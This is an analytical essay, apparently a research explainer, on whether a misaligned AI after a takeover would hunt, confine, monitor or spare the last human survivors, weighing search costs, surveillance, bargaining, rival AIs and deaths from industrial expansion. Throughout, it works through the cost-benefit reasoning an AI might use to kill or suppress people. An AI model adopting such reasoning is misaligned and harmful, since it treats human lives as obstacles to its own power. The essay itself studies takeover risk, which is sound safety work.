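It also matters whether the AI's preference for sparing people grows with its wealth, because a fixed preference counts for almost nothing when the stakes are astronomical. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes imagined an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it can use. That AI would give up at most eight stars to spare 8,000 survivors. By Ord's estimate, it loses thousands of stars with every second of delay, so it wouldn't wait even a hundredth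 of a second to save them. By contrast, an AI willing to give up a billionth of whatever it owned would still do so after it had reached other galaxies.

An AI could also fail to act on a preference it has. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations almost never do a good job on tiny priorities that take few resources and are unlike the rest of their work. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would, for the same reason, neglect a slight wish to keep humans alive. It could just as easily neglect a slight wish for the last survivors to be dead.

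## Watching or confining survivors instead of killing them

An AI that sees survivors as a threat could make them harmless without killing them. If it took the servers from the engineers in the bunker and dismantled any industry the farmers in the valley started, both groups would lose most of their ability to hurt it.

### Taking away chips and power

Removing a capability from survivors can make hunting them pointless even where it would otherwise be worthwhile. Suppose survivors have a one-in-a-billion chance of defeating the AI completely. A search with a 90% chance of success would save the AI 900 trillionths of its long-run resources on average, and the AI would lose 2.7 trillionths from a five-day delay at Ord's rate. If the AI had already removed 99.9% of the danger by denying people chips and power, the same search would save only 0.9 trillionths. That is less than the AI would lose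 from the delay, so it would do better not to search.

An AI could deny survivors advanced technology without monitoring everything they do. A commenter on *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum post about protecting civilization from very destructive inventions, doubted that such protection requires total surveillance, because the manufacture of computers and phones already has some narrow bottlenecks. The bottlenecks would be even narrower for survivors, since even purifying the silicon takes a lot of power. An AI that kept them from building large power stations would also keep them from nearly everything that depends on those stations, and it wouldn't need to know which survivors used to design chips.

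Denial works less well against old computers, which are easy to hide in a basement, but that danger fades as they wear out. Denial also wouldn't prevent sabotage.

### Soares's objection and the AI guards

Soares objects to monitoring in a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*. He asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" at its rear. He thinks killing people sounds much easier than building monitoring that catches and stops every attempt to make a competing superintelligence, while the people being watched try to subvert it.

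A commenter replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person. The guards would use little energy compared with keeping the people alive, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. They could also help run the place where people lived and control its technology.

A person eats about 100 watts' worth of food. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* explores what would follow if AI could do the work of top professionals on 20 watts, as human brains do. At that efficiency, the thinking of five AI guards would take about as much energy as one person eats, and much less than the sunlight needed to grow that food.

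Current AI is far less efficient. If each guard needed its own 10-kilowatt server, five guards for each of 8,000 survivors would draw 400 megawatts, a little under half of what Colossus 2 has. For 80 million survivors, the guards would need more electricity than the whole world uses now. That is still only about a hundredth of a trillionth of the sun's output, so the commenter is right about an AI that can draw on much of the sun's energy. But an AI that has just won and has only a handful of data centers might not have enough power to guard everyone.

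Soares was more worried about whether monitoring would work than about how much energy it would use. Adding guards helps little if they all have the same blind spot. But his objection is hard to reconcile with his view that a superintelligence would outthink people by a wide margin, because the guards would be superintelligent too. He could answer that people would need to fool them only once.

### What watching everyone would cost a human society

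*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes what close monitoring of a whole population might look like. Bostrom imagines that somebody discovers a really easy way to destroy a city. For civilization to survive, states would have to stop people while they were still preparing an attack. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. Bostrom says that some inventions might make such a system necessary, but he does not say whether anyone should build it.

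He calculates that the world could run the system for less than 1% of its GDP if it cost about $140 per person per year. For the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the total would be roughly $1.1 trillion a year. That is slightly over 1% of world GDP at market exchange rates, and under 1% after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries.

The $140 is an assumption about how far prices might fall. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, reports that having a model like Google's Gemini analyze video seems to cost roughly 10 cents an hour. Around the clock, that comes to $876 a year, about six times Bostrom's figure, without the tags or the officers. But AI prices have fallen quickly, and the software can already do some of what Bostrom had in mind. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) discusses systems that let intelligence officers search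 video by describing behavior in ordinary words, such as one man handing another a bag.

At Bostrom's price per person, watching 8,000 survivors would cost $1.1 million a year. An AI with an economy ten thousand times as large as today's could pay for this with about a trillionth of its income.

However, the price leaves out the cost of finding people, because governments already know where most of their citizens live. They can hand out tags and arrest anyone who refuses to wear one. The family with the vegetable patch would not come into town to be tagged, so the AI would have to find them first.

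### The AI would have to find people before it could watch them

Guarding every survivor would require the same search as killing every survivor, and the AI would miss the same people. The search accounts for nearly all the resources used in pursuit. Killing someone the AI has already found would take very little more, while guarding that person and all their descendants could go on for as long as any were alive. An AI that was truly indifferent to people would therefore save nothing by finding them and then watching them instead of killing them. Soares is right about this case, even though guarding uses so little energy, because killing uses even less.

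Even a very weak preference for keeping people alive might change this, provided that the AI trusted the guards. Once it has searched for survivors, it saves little by killing them.

The AI could avoid most of the search by watching for industry, since a power station is hard to miss and stays in one place for years. It would never have to find foragers in the forest, and it could ignore farmers until they built something that could threaten it. Stopping survivors from rebuilding industry could therefore take fewer resources than hunting them down, even though guarding every person would not.

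### How reliable the monitoring has to be, and for how long

Bostrom writes that whether preventive policing is feasible depends on how long the preparations take, how observable they are, and whether the police can tell them apart from things people should be free to do. In the valley, thousands of people would have to work in the open for decades at least. The AI also wouldn't have to care whether a project was dangerous or innocent, because it would lose nothing by destroying a pottery kiln it wrongly suspected. The bunker is much harder to police, because its engineers could start a saved model indoors within minutes, and doing so would look like ordinary office work.

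Even poor monitoring can stop a slow project. If survivors need thirty years to build a chip industry and the AI has only a 50% chance of noticing in any given year, the chance that it never notices is about one in a billion. This assumes that the chance of noticing each year is independent of the other years. If people have found a cave that the AI never checks, thirty years of monitoring are no better than one. Soares's clever antagonists would look for such a cave, but to build chips there, they would need room for a power station, a chemical plant and several thousand workers.

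The monitoring also has to keep working. Even if the chance of failure were only one in a billion per century, the chance of at least one failure would be about 5% over the roughly 50 million centuries the sun has left. People can learn from earlier attempts, and over millions of years somebody might discover a way to build an AI that the guards don't recognize. Killing the survivors would end the problem permanently, provided the AI missed no one.

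But the AI probably wouldn't need to watch them for that long, because once it has spread to many other stars, survivors who escape its control on Earth can take only a negligible share of what it has. If the dangerous period lasts a thousand years, the same guards have a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of failing in that time. If any failure meant total defeat, the five-day search would still prevent an expected loss more than 3,000 times as large as the loss it caused.

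But if monitoring failed, survivors would only gain a chance to build a rival AI, which would then have to overcome a lead of many decades. If the rival had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of winning, the search would save 0.9 trillionths, less than the 2.7 trillionths it would use. The AI would therefore need near-perfect monitoring only if it had a real chance of losing the resulting fight, and mediocre monitoring would be enough if it were almost certain to win.

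### Moving survivors to one place

The AI could also confine the people it found. Guarding 8,000 people in one valley would take less effort than watching 8,000 people spread across every continent, and the AI could choose a valley with no coal or scrap metal. Engineers and farmers held together would be more dangerous than either group alone, but they would have no servers and little to build with.

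In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt ranks some ways of keeping people alive by the share of the AI's resources they would use. Preserving the Earth would use the most, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people physically alive, perhaps in a shelter, would use less. Keeping them only as uploads, which are digital copies of their brains running on a computer, might use about a trillionth. The AI could easily control uploads because they would run on its own machines, but Greenblatt counts uploading people as killing them if they would object to it on reflection.

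John-Clark Levin, who responded to those notes in 2026, thinks there are few stable outcomes in which an AI kills billions of people and lets the rest live. In Levin's view, people facing the prospect of boiling oceans would resist desperately, so either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin allows that a tiny number of people might survive in zoo-like conditions, and puts the combined chance of that or outright extinction at 29%.

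This is a reasonable argument about people who can still fight. Levin adds that humans become vastly more vulnerable once their armies, hospitals, power grids and supply chains fail. But they also become much less of a threat, and the argument holds only if they remain dangerous enough to be worth exterminating. Scattered survivors with hand tools may be among the few exceptions Levin has in mind.

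### Whether the two sides could make a deal

Survivors might offer to give up computers forever if the AI left them alone. Political scientists have studied why such offers fail. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argues that because war is costly, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they may not reach it is that each side knows things about its own strength that it has an incentive to lie about. The other is the commitment problem, in which a side cannot credibly promise to keep the deal.

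For example, suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, and one has a 95% chance of winning a war that would cost each side 5. Fighting is then worth 90 to the stronger state and nothing to the weaker one, so both would gain by splitting the territory 95 to 5. But if the weaker state will have an even chance of winning in twenty years, fighting will then be worth 45 to it, and it will demand at least that much. The stronger state could then keep no more than 55, so if it cares mostly about the long run, it may attack now. The weaker state would promise never to ask for more, but nobody could hold it to the promise. Fearon argues that this inability to commit explains preventive wars, and that a shift in power alone would not cause them.

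An AI might want undivided control of the planet, which could prevent a deal. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible things are commitment problems too, because two sides who can't divide a prize could still draw lots for it if each trusted the other to accept the result.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to the period before anyone has built a superintelligence, and argues that commitment problems in particular could lead states to attack before a rival builds one. After a takeover, the farmers in the valley might seem to be in the position of the rising state, because they could sincerely promise to stay farmers but couldn't bind their great-grandchildren to that promise.

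The comparison with Fearon's states fails in two ways. First, the farmers may grow stronger, but an AI that is still expanding grows stronger much faster, so they fall further behind. Second, Fearon's states have no higher authority to enforce their agreements, whereas the victorious AI can enforce the terms itself. If it can see a power station and destroy it, it doesn't have to trust the survivors' promise not to build one. The commitment problem therefore matters only where survivors could break the deal without the AI noticing until it was too late, as the engineers in the bunker might.

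The AI has a worse commitment problem. It can't credibly promise to spare anyone, because nobody could punish it for changing its mind and it has just destroyed the survivors' civilization. Survivors would therefore give it little help with monitoring them. If it invited people to come to a safe valley and register, many would assume it was a trap and hide. Those who did come would have good reason to lie about their skills. A chip designer, for example, would presumably claim a different occupation.

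### Bees, jellyfish and human survivors

A more optimistic argument, drawn from biology and game theory, is that powerful creatures with conflicting goals seldom wipe each other out and usually end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents among their young, and the wolves mostly leave the young monkeys alone. People could kill an enormous number of bees but want them for pollination. Swimmers keep away from jellyfish, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. A more capable AI could more easily kill people, but it could also more easily avoid or cooperate with them, so we can't tell from its capability alone which it would do.

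That last point is correct, but the examples are less convincing. Bees are safe because they do something useful that people can't easily replace. Scattered survivors would have almost nothing to trade, and an AI that could run a planet without them would hardly need their labor.

*Living with AGI*, an essay on how humanity might avoid extinction, suggests that an AI might keep a small population of human caretakers as a backup in case a disaster disabled its machines. A commenter called this surprisingly inefficient and asked whether a superintelligence couldn't design a more robust backup. People do have one advantage, which is that some events that ruin electronics, such as a severe solar storm, leave them unharmed. But caretakers who were able to restart the AI might well choose to leave it off.

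Avoidance and indifference fit better because they don't require survivors to offer anything. People tolerate jellyfish because exterminating them would be a huge job and the most a jellyfish will ever do is sting. The foragers in the forest are in much the same position, but the engineers might later do far more harm than they have so far.

Counting how many pairs of species coexist is also misleading, because most pairs hardly ever meet, let alone fight for control of a planet. The survivors considered here belong to a species that has just lost such a fight.

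Smallpox is one natural enemy that people have hunted almost to extinction. Health workers tracked it across the world until the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977, because it would have spread again from any outbreak they missed. Countries could then stop vaccinating against it. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep live samples under guard, and governments have put off destroying them for decades, partly because researchers might still need them.

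## How the AI's strength, rival AIs and time change the answer

Survivors are most dangerous to the AI on the day it wins. Some of them still have working servers, some know how the AI works, and the AI may depend on a single plant for an essential part. That is also when it has the fewest machines to send after them. Ten years later it might have a thousand times as many, but by then the survivors' servers are failing and the AI has built spare plants. The AI's reason to pursue survivors may therefore weaken as its ability to do so grows.

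The AI might still hunt some survivors. The danger they pose and the delay from hunting them both shrink as the AI grows, so the answer depends on which shrinks faster. In the earlier example of an AI that doubles its robots every year, a search after ten years would set it back five days, losing it 2.7 trillionths of its long-run resources at Ord's rate. After twenty years, the same search would set it back seven minutes, losing it about 0.003 trillionths.

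Suppose that after ten years the survivors have a one-in-a-trillion chance of defeating the AI completely. A search with a 90% chance of success removes 0.9 trillionths of risk, so it isn't worth 2.7 trillionths. Ten years later, the same search is worth doing unless the danger has fallen more than about 300-fold. The danger could easily fall that much if it comes from old servers, but it might not if it comes from the AI's mistaken beliefs about the survivors, since building more robots doesn't correct those beliefs.

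### An AI that has barely won

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano gives two ways weakness could lead an AI to kill people. It might threaten people to make them back down, then carry out the threats. Or it might struggle to make sure humans aren't a threat without killing them. A strong AI could guard its own power stations and watch for new ones. A weak AI may not yet have enough machines to do either, so it might kill people instead.

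Greenblatt similarly argues in the Redwood Research notes that if a takeover leaves the AI without total dominance, killing most people might slightly or significantly improve its odds of staying in power. He thinks a larger share of people would probably die in the takeover itself if the AIs were less powerful. Leaving aside cases in which industrial expansion kills everyone, he guesses that the takeover would kill about 25% of people on average and have a 5% chance of causing extinction.

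Under both arguments, an AI has a stronger reason to kill billions of people than to go after the last few thousand. Killing most people breaks up the armies, governments and companies that could take power back. Once those are gone, the AI gains much less security from each further death, and each remaining person is far harder to find.

A weak AI would also take a risk by searching. If it has two million robots and sends out half of them, its economy falls a year behind, which loses it only 200 trillionths at Ord's rate. It is in more danger from having a million fewer robots to repair power stations and guard the one plant it can't replace. If their absence adds a one-in-a-thousand chance that the AI loses everything, the search has to remove more risk than that to be worthwhile. A weak AI would therefore probably not sweep the planet, though it might attack a few groups it already knew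 about and had particular reason to fear, such as the engineers in the bunker.

One commenter on Soares's essay thought that an AI has reason to fear a rival built by humans only while its dominance is incomplete. After that, the commenter argued, the AI is by far the best builder of new superintelligences, so it should worry about whether its own successors will share its goals. Another commenter replied that the AI can have both problems at once. That is true, but an AI that can safely build successors smarter than itself has presumably solved a harder problem than containing whatever the survivors build.

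### What a weak AI might still need people for

An AI that outlasts civilization must be able to run without human technicians, as the RAND team pointed out, but it might run much better with them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could maintain and expand their own mines, power plants and chip factories with no human labor. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

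Cotra and Lee also disagree about an earlier stage, in which millions of robots do most of the work and people do the rest, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI can direct them. Cotra suggests a few thousand people might be enough. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because the leftover tasks are spread over the world. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do the 1% of the work that the robots can't.

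If Lee is right, an AI that destroyed civilization too early would have killed most of its own workforce, and it might look for survivors to recruit. It might want the engineers most, although they are also the most dangerous. Lee points out that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip plant is unwritten, and that if everyone in the industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra expects AI systems to have learned these jobs already, because automating them is profitable, or to work them out by trial and error. In that case the AI would need people only for manual labor, and the farmers in the valley would be as useful to it as the engineers.

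A weak AI might need people's support as well as their labor. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how AIs no more capable than people could recruit human allies. Greenblatt thinks killing fewer people might help an AI keep such allies for a transitional period.

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, the philosopher Mohseni (2026) models how much protection this gives people. Their leverage over an AI that doesn't care about them is what the AI would lose without their help plus the damage they could do if bargaining failed. If the AI would produce 30% less without people, and they could destroy another 10% of what it can produce, it would give up at most 40% of the resources to reach an agreement. Mohseni assumes both numbers shrink as the AI becomes more capable, because it learns to do without people and the same damage becomes a smaller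 share of its growing output.

Being useful protects scattered survivors, because the AI loses their work if it kills them. Being able to do damage protects them only if they can still do it when the AI attacks, and otherwise that ability is a reason to kill them first. Mohseni also shows that when several identical human groups can supply what the AI needs, each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. A hundred similar farming valleys would therefore have little bargaining power unless they acted together, which is hard without radios.

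The AI would eventually stop needing human labor. In a separate post, Ajeya Cotra describes a stage, well after AI first becomes self-sufficient, at which humans would be "worse than useless" at any physical task with a measurable outcome. An AI at that stage would lose nothing by killing people, but it would also have little to fear from them. Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees, provided the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have.

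### Survivors as allies of a rival AI

Survivors could become dangerous even to a strong AI if a rival AI helped them. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* draws on the political scientist Jack Levy's work on preventive war, which found that a state has much less reason to attack a rising rival whose potential for growth is limited. Survivors on their own are limited by their numbers and by how long it takes to rebuild industry, but a rival AI could give them chips and electricity, arm them, or shelter them in territory the victorious AI doesn't control.

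A rival that was short of machines might gain a lot in return. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes how Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men in 1519. After heavy losses, he fled the Aztec capital and took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city already considering rebellion against the Aztecs. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, who made up about 99% of his army. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

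If survivors are like the Tlaxcalans, the victorious AI has reason to fear them even if they could never defeat it alone, because they could help a rival AI. How much they would help depends on the rival's size. Eighty million people would be an enormous help to an AI with 100,000 robots, but eight thousand people would add less than 0.01% to the workforce of an AI with 100 million robots. Similarly, Mohseni argues that AIs competing for human partners will offer humans more, but never more than the humans contribute, and that contribution goes to zero as the AIs stop needing them.

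The victorious AI could try to kill survivors before a rival AI reached them, but this could easily backfire. Cortés found allies among people who resented Aztec rule, and an AI that hunted people would likewise give those still alive a strong reason to join the rival. It might do better to recruit them first or leave them alone.

Rivalry also makes speed far more valuable. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Growing a couple of days faster hardly changes what all the AIs together will eventually have, but it can give one of them a much larger share. Suppose two equally large AIs each double every year and will eventually divide everything in proportion to their size. If one falls five days behind because it is searching for survivors, it ends up about 1% smaller than the other, and its share drops from 50% to 49.75%.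 That loss is more than 900 million times what an AI with no rival would lose from the same delay.

An AI in such a race would therefore be very reluctant to search the whole planet for harmless people, but it would have much more reason to act against a group that was about to help its rival. It would also be less willing to leave people any land or energy that it could use to grow, so many could die without being hunted.

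### If the AIs settle their differences

A contest between AIs might end in a deal. One commenter on Soares's essay thought that several AIs could agree to split the universe and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. Another objected that AIs can trade with humans too, and that it isn't clear why AIs would coordinate more easily with each other than with people. That objection is reasonable while humans still have companies and armies, but scattered survivors would have little to offer and probably wouldn't know that negotiations were taking place.

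*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that misaligned AIs would side with each other against humans even if their goals differed. Some people hope instead to play such AIs off against each other, since they would have no loyalty to one another. The conquistadors are some evidence against relying on this, because they show that infighting within the stronger side doesn't necessarily save the weaker side. Kokotajlo notes that Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and that Pizarro's men fought a civil war in the middle of conquering Peru, yet both conquests succeeded. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and a few conquests from one period can't show how AIs would behave.

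A settlement would remove one reason to hunt survivors, because no AI would still be looking for human allies. Each AI could also tolerate a few days' delay again. If even one of them had a small preference for keeping people alive, it could ask for that in the deal, and the others would give up very little by agreeing. But AIs that didn't trust each other might want to remove any survivors whom one side could secretly arm.

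The AIs might also fail to reach a settlement. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), stefan.torges argues that bargaining between several AI systems could fail catastrophically, and that their developers can't safely rely on the systems to prevent this. Survivors could then be caught between AIs that care too much about speed to set anything aside for them.

### How small risks add up

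Even a tiny risk can become large if it lasts long enough. If survivors have a constant one-in-a-million chance of defeating the AI in each century, their total chance reaches about 1% after 10,000 centuries. An AI that expects to exist for billions of years could see this as a strong reason to kill everyone early.

But the chance would probably change as the AI's lead grew. If it started at one in a million and halved every century, the total would never exceed two in a million, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to 2. The table shows how the total depends on the way the chance changes, over 10,000 centuries and over the roughly 50 million centuries the sun has left.

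| Chance of defeat in each century | Total after 10,000 centuries | Total after 50 million centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at one in a million | 1% | Nearly 100% |
| Starts at one in a million and falls by 1% each century | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Starts at one in a million and halves each century | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| Halves each century until it reaches about one in a billion, then stays there | 0.0012% | 5% |

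The last row is the hardest case for the AI. For the first thousand years the risk seems to be disappearing, but a small part of it remains, and over billions of years that part makes up almost all of the total risk. This could happen if the AI stopped improving. The commenter who thought human-built rivals matter only during the transition made an exception for a world in which intelligence has a ceiling not far above the human level. There, a rival built later could become as clever as the victorious AI, though with far fewer resources.

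Pursuit can still be worthwhile even if the risk from survivors shrinks over time. A risk of two in a million is two million trillionths, while a five-day search loses the AI only 2.7 trillionths of what is at stake. If the risk halves every century, it takes 20 centuries to fall below two trillionths, at which point the search is no longer worthwhile. These figures also assume that survivors could take everything, which stops being true once the AI has settled other stars.

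### Whether to wait

If the AI with the doubling robots delays its search from the tenth year to the twentieth, it avoids nearly all of the 2.7 trillionths it would otherwise lose. But if the survivors have a steady one-in-a-million chance per century of defeating it, those ten years add a risk of 100,000 trillionths, so waiting would be much worse than searching in the tenth year.

The valley of farmers is different, because the farmers can't build a chip industry in ten years. Even if they had a one-in-a-thousand chance of eventually producing a rival that won, almost none of that danger would fall within the next decade. The AI would lose almost nothing by waiting, as long as it could still act later. Its decision to wait depends on the danger during the wait, which can be close to zero even when the total danger is large.

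Waiting also gives the AI time to see which threats appear. Some groups will die out, and others will lose their knowledge of computers. The AI may also discover that it needs people for something, and it can't bring them back once it has killed them. If a dangerous project appears, the AI could attack only that project. Goldstein mentions that Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, without killing everyone who might one day build another reactor.

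The AI can't gain from waiting forever, though. When a search would take 2.7 trillionths of its resources, waiting another year for those resources to double saves about 1.35 trillionths. Once a search would take only 0.003 trillionths, another year saves just 0.0015 trillionths, and even a very small danger from survivors outweighs that. An AI that kept comparing the danger with the savings would eventually search, unless the danger had fallen even faster than the share of resources a search would take.

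Delay would be a mistake if the survivors' power could grow suddenly. Goldstein notes that sudden shifts in power are especially likely to cause war, partly because the declining side has less time to find another response. Farmers who have to open a mine before they can build a power station would give the AI decades of warning. But the engineers in the bunker could start a saved model tomorrow, so an AI that waited until searching was easier would leave them alone during the only period when they were dangerous.

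An AI that has stopped growing also has little reason to wait. Its searches won't get easier, while a population that grows by 1% a year will be 2.7 times as large after a century. If a rival AI is also looking for the engineers, the victorious AI needs to reach them first.

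## Whether survivors would die even if no one hunted them

An AI that keeps growing could kill the farmers in the valley without hunting them, fearing them or even knowing they exist. Its factories, power plants and computers might make the valley too hot, too dark or too poisonous to live in.

### Heat, lost sunlight and burned forests

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Human industry releases only about a six-thousandth as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun, so this heat barely warms the planet. But suppose an AI starts with one data center the size of Colossus 2 and doubles its power use every year. After about 20 years it releases 1% as much heat as the Earth absorbs, enough to warm the surface by slightly less than 1°C. Seven years later the figure reaches 100%, and the average temperature eventually rises by about 50°C, even before counting the extra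 water vapor, which traps more heat. In very humid air, people die within hours at around 35°C because sweating no longer cools them. Survivors might notice nothing unusual for most of those 27 years.

Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, since they mostly use energy that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, but they take up land. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all jobs and become the main customers as well as the main producers. Covering farmland with solar panels then pays better than growing food, and nobody stops pollution that poisons people but doesn't harm machines. Within a few years, most of the remaining people have starved or died of other side effects, although nobody set out to kill them.

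The people in that story lose their land because machines can outbid them. An AI that had destroyed civilization could take the land without paying. The machines in the story also deliberately kill violent protesters "as pests". If people die because they are slightly in the way, Greenblatt counts them as victims of expansion, which seems reasonable, since the AI did not go looking for them.

The AI would probably want more energy than it could collect on the ground. According to *On eating the sun*, the sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and an AI needs mass and energy for computers. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares expects the Earth to freeze when the AI surrounds the sun with energy collectors or tears it apart. Tearing the sun apart would certainly freeze the Earth. Collectors closer to the sun than we are would re-emit the energy as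 infrared, so the Earth might stay warm but dark. Without sunlight, crops would fail in either case.

Soares also thinks an indifferent AI would burn living things for fuel. He estimates that burning everything alive on a square meter of land would yield a one-time gain of about ten times the energy of a day of sunlight on the same spot, though he admits he hadn't checked that figure for years. Christiano calls the gain a rounding error, and he thinks climate damage from rapid industry is much more likely to kill people than lost sunlight. Soares argues that the AI can use both sunlight and living things. If nothing makes it want to leave the forest alone, it will burn the forest as long as it gets more energy out than it puts in.

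### Why living far away would not help

Some tournament forecasters thought that people in remote places would survive because an AI would have no reason to attack them. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* answers that the harm from a growing industrial system, unlike that from a nuclear explosion, isn't limited to one area. Foragers in a remote forest breathe the same air as everyone else and depend on the same sun. If the AI took the planet apart for raw materials, or cooled it to near absolute zero so that its computers ran more efficiently, they would die too.

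The foragers might even die first, because they have no stored food and can't cool their homes. The engineers in the bunker have several years of supplies and a generator to run fans and pumps. Expansion would therefore tend to kill the least dangerous survivors first, so the AI couldn't rely on it to kill the engineers in time.

The AI could leave the farmers in the valley to die as the Earth becomes unlivable. They would need centuries to build a chip industry, and in the example above they have 27 years. An AI that is going to make the Earth unlivable within a few decades has very little reason to hunt people who would need much longer than that to threaten it.

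All of this assumes that the AI expands quickly, does much of its expansion on Earth, and makes no effort to protect people. Greenblatt thinks that it could leave the Earth intact by expanding more in space, and that this would delay it by less than three years and probably less than one. A patient AI would lose very little by waiting that long, so even a small preference for keeping people alive could lead it to accept the delay.

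### Greenblatt's estimates

In his September 2025 Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25% chance of extinction, and that on average about 50% of people die. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He defines extinction as the takeover causing every human to die within 300 years, so it would not count if the last survivors died out after 400.

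Expansion accounts for about 15 of the 25 percentage points. Greenblatt starts from the view that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of growth. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small reason to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small reason isn't enough. The chance that people are spared is therefore 85% times 80%, or roughly 70%.

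Two further possibilities raise this to about 75%. The AI might care enough about people to spend over a thousandth of its resources on them, which Greenblatt considers perhaps 30% likely. Or it might not want to expand quickly. In the remaining 25% of cases, expansion kills a large share of humanity, and in 15% it kills everyone.

An active wish to kill people adds about 4 percentage points to Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction. He gives a 5% chance that the takeover itself, or killing people afterwards to keep power, would cause extinction. This 5% applies only if expansion hasn't already killed everyone, so it adds slightly over 4 points. The three parts come to about 23%, which he rounds up to 25%.

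On average, about 51% of people die, which is higher than the 25% chance of extinction because many people can die without everyone dying. Extinction contributes 25 percentage points to that average. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, which adds another 26 points.

Hunting down scattered survivors is only part of the last 5%. That figure also covers deaths while the AI is seizing power, deaths from failed attempts by other AIs, and mass killings that leave some people alive to be hunted later. Greenblatt doesn't say how much of the 5% comes from hunting. If it were half, fear of the last survivors would add about two points to the chance of extinction.

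Greenblatt's estimates have also changed a lot. In his comment on Soares's essay, he gave a two-thirds chance of an AI killing the last 1% of people. He had put the chance of reaching that stage at 50%, which makes extinction about 33% likely. He later lowered the 50% to about 20%, which puts extinction below 20%, and then arrived at 25% in the notes.

The two-thirds figure may be more relevant to scattered survivors than the 25%, which covers every kind of takeover, including those in which hardly anyone dies. An AI that has already let most of humanity die is less likely to care about people.

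### Where a small wish to spare people might come from

Greenblatt's result depends heavily on his 85% chance that an AI would care even a little. A commenter on his notes puts that chance at no more than 10% to 15%. At 15%, the chance that a small preference exists and is enough falls from about 70% to 12%, and expansion would probably kill everyone.

Training might leave some concern for people even in an AI that betrays them, because developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for being useful to people. Christiano made a related argument in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, another 2023 essay by Soares. People care a little about creatures that have no power over them. Since humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, Christiano thinks it would be strange to be confident that AIs will lack this trait.

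Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic. As Christiano summarizes his view, human kindness came from a series of accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favors and their partial reliance on empathy to understand one another. On this view, aliens might have a 5% chance of turning out kind, and AIs trained by current methods almost none. Christiano finds this unconvincing because Yudkowsky lists about ten such accidents, and a trait with that many possible causes doesn't sound especially rare. Humans are only one species, which makes them weak evidence about minds in general, but an AI that learned from billions of pages of human writing has more in common with them than an alien would.

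The other possible source is trade. The AI might one day meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something for the other because they expect the other to do the same. In Christiano's example, people who had kept control of their own world might simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that treat humans kindly. A victorious AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have some reason to be kind.

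Greenblatt gives trade slightly more weight than kindness. The commenter who allowed only 10% to 15% thinks the aliens would have to be kind in a very particular way, minding that humans were gone even if they could have a trillion other happy beings instead. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he thinks most people would call that death.

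### Whether a small wish would be enough

Greenblatt's 20% covers several ways an AI with a small preference for keeping people alive might still let them die. It might be so impatient that it would rather lose a millionth of its resources than wait a month. It might be racing other AIs and unable to reach an agreement with them. Or it might never get around to helping.

The AI would also have to find scattered survivors to save them. If it planned to overheat the planet and keep people in shelters, it would first have to bring them there. Greenblatt thinks gathering everyone up would probably take less than a month, but this is a guess about humanity in general. The family with the vegetable patch would be as hard for a rescuer to find as for a killer, and they would have good reason to hide from both. An AI that cared slightly might shelter the people it found easily and let the others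 die. To save people without finding them, it would have to keep the whole Earth livable, which would use more of its resources.

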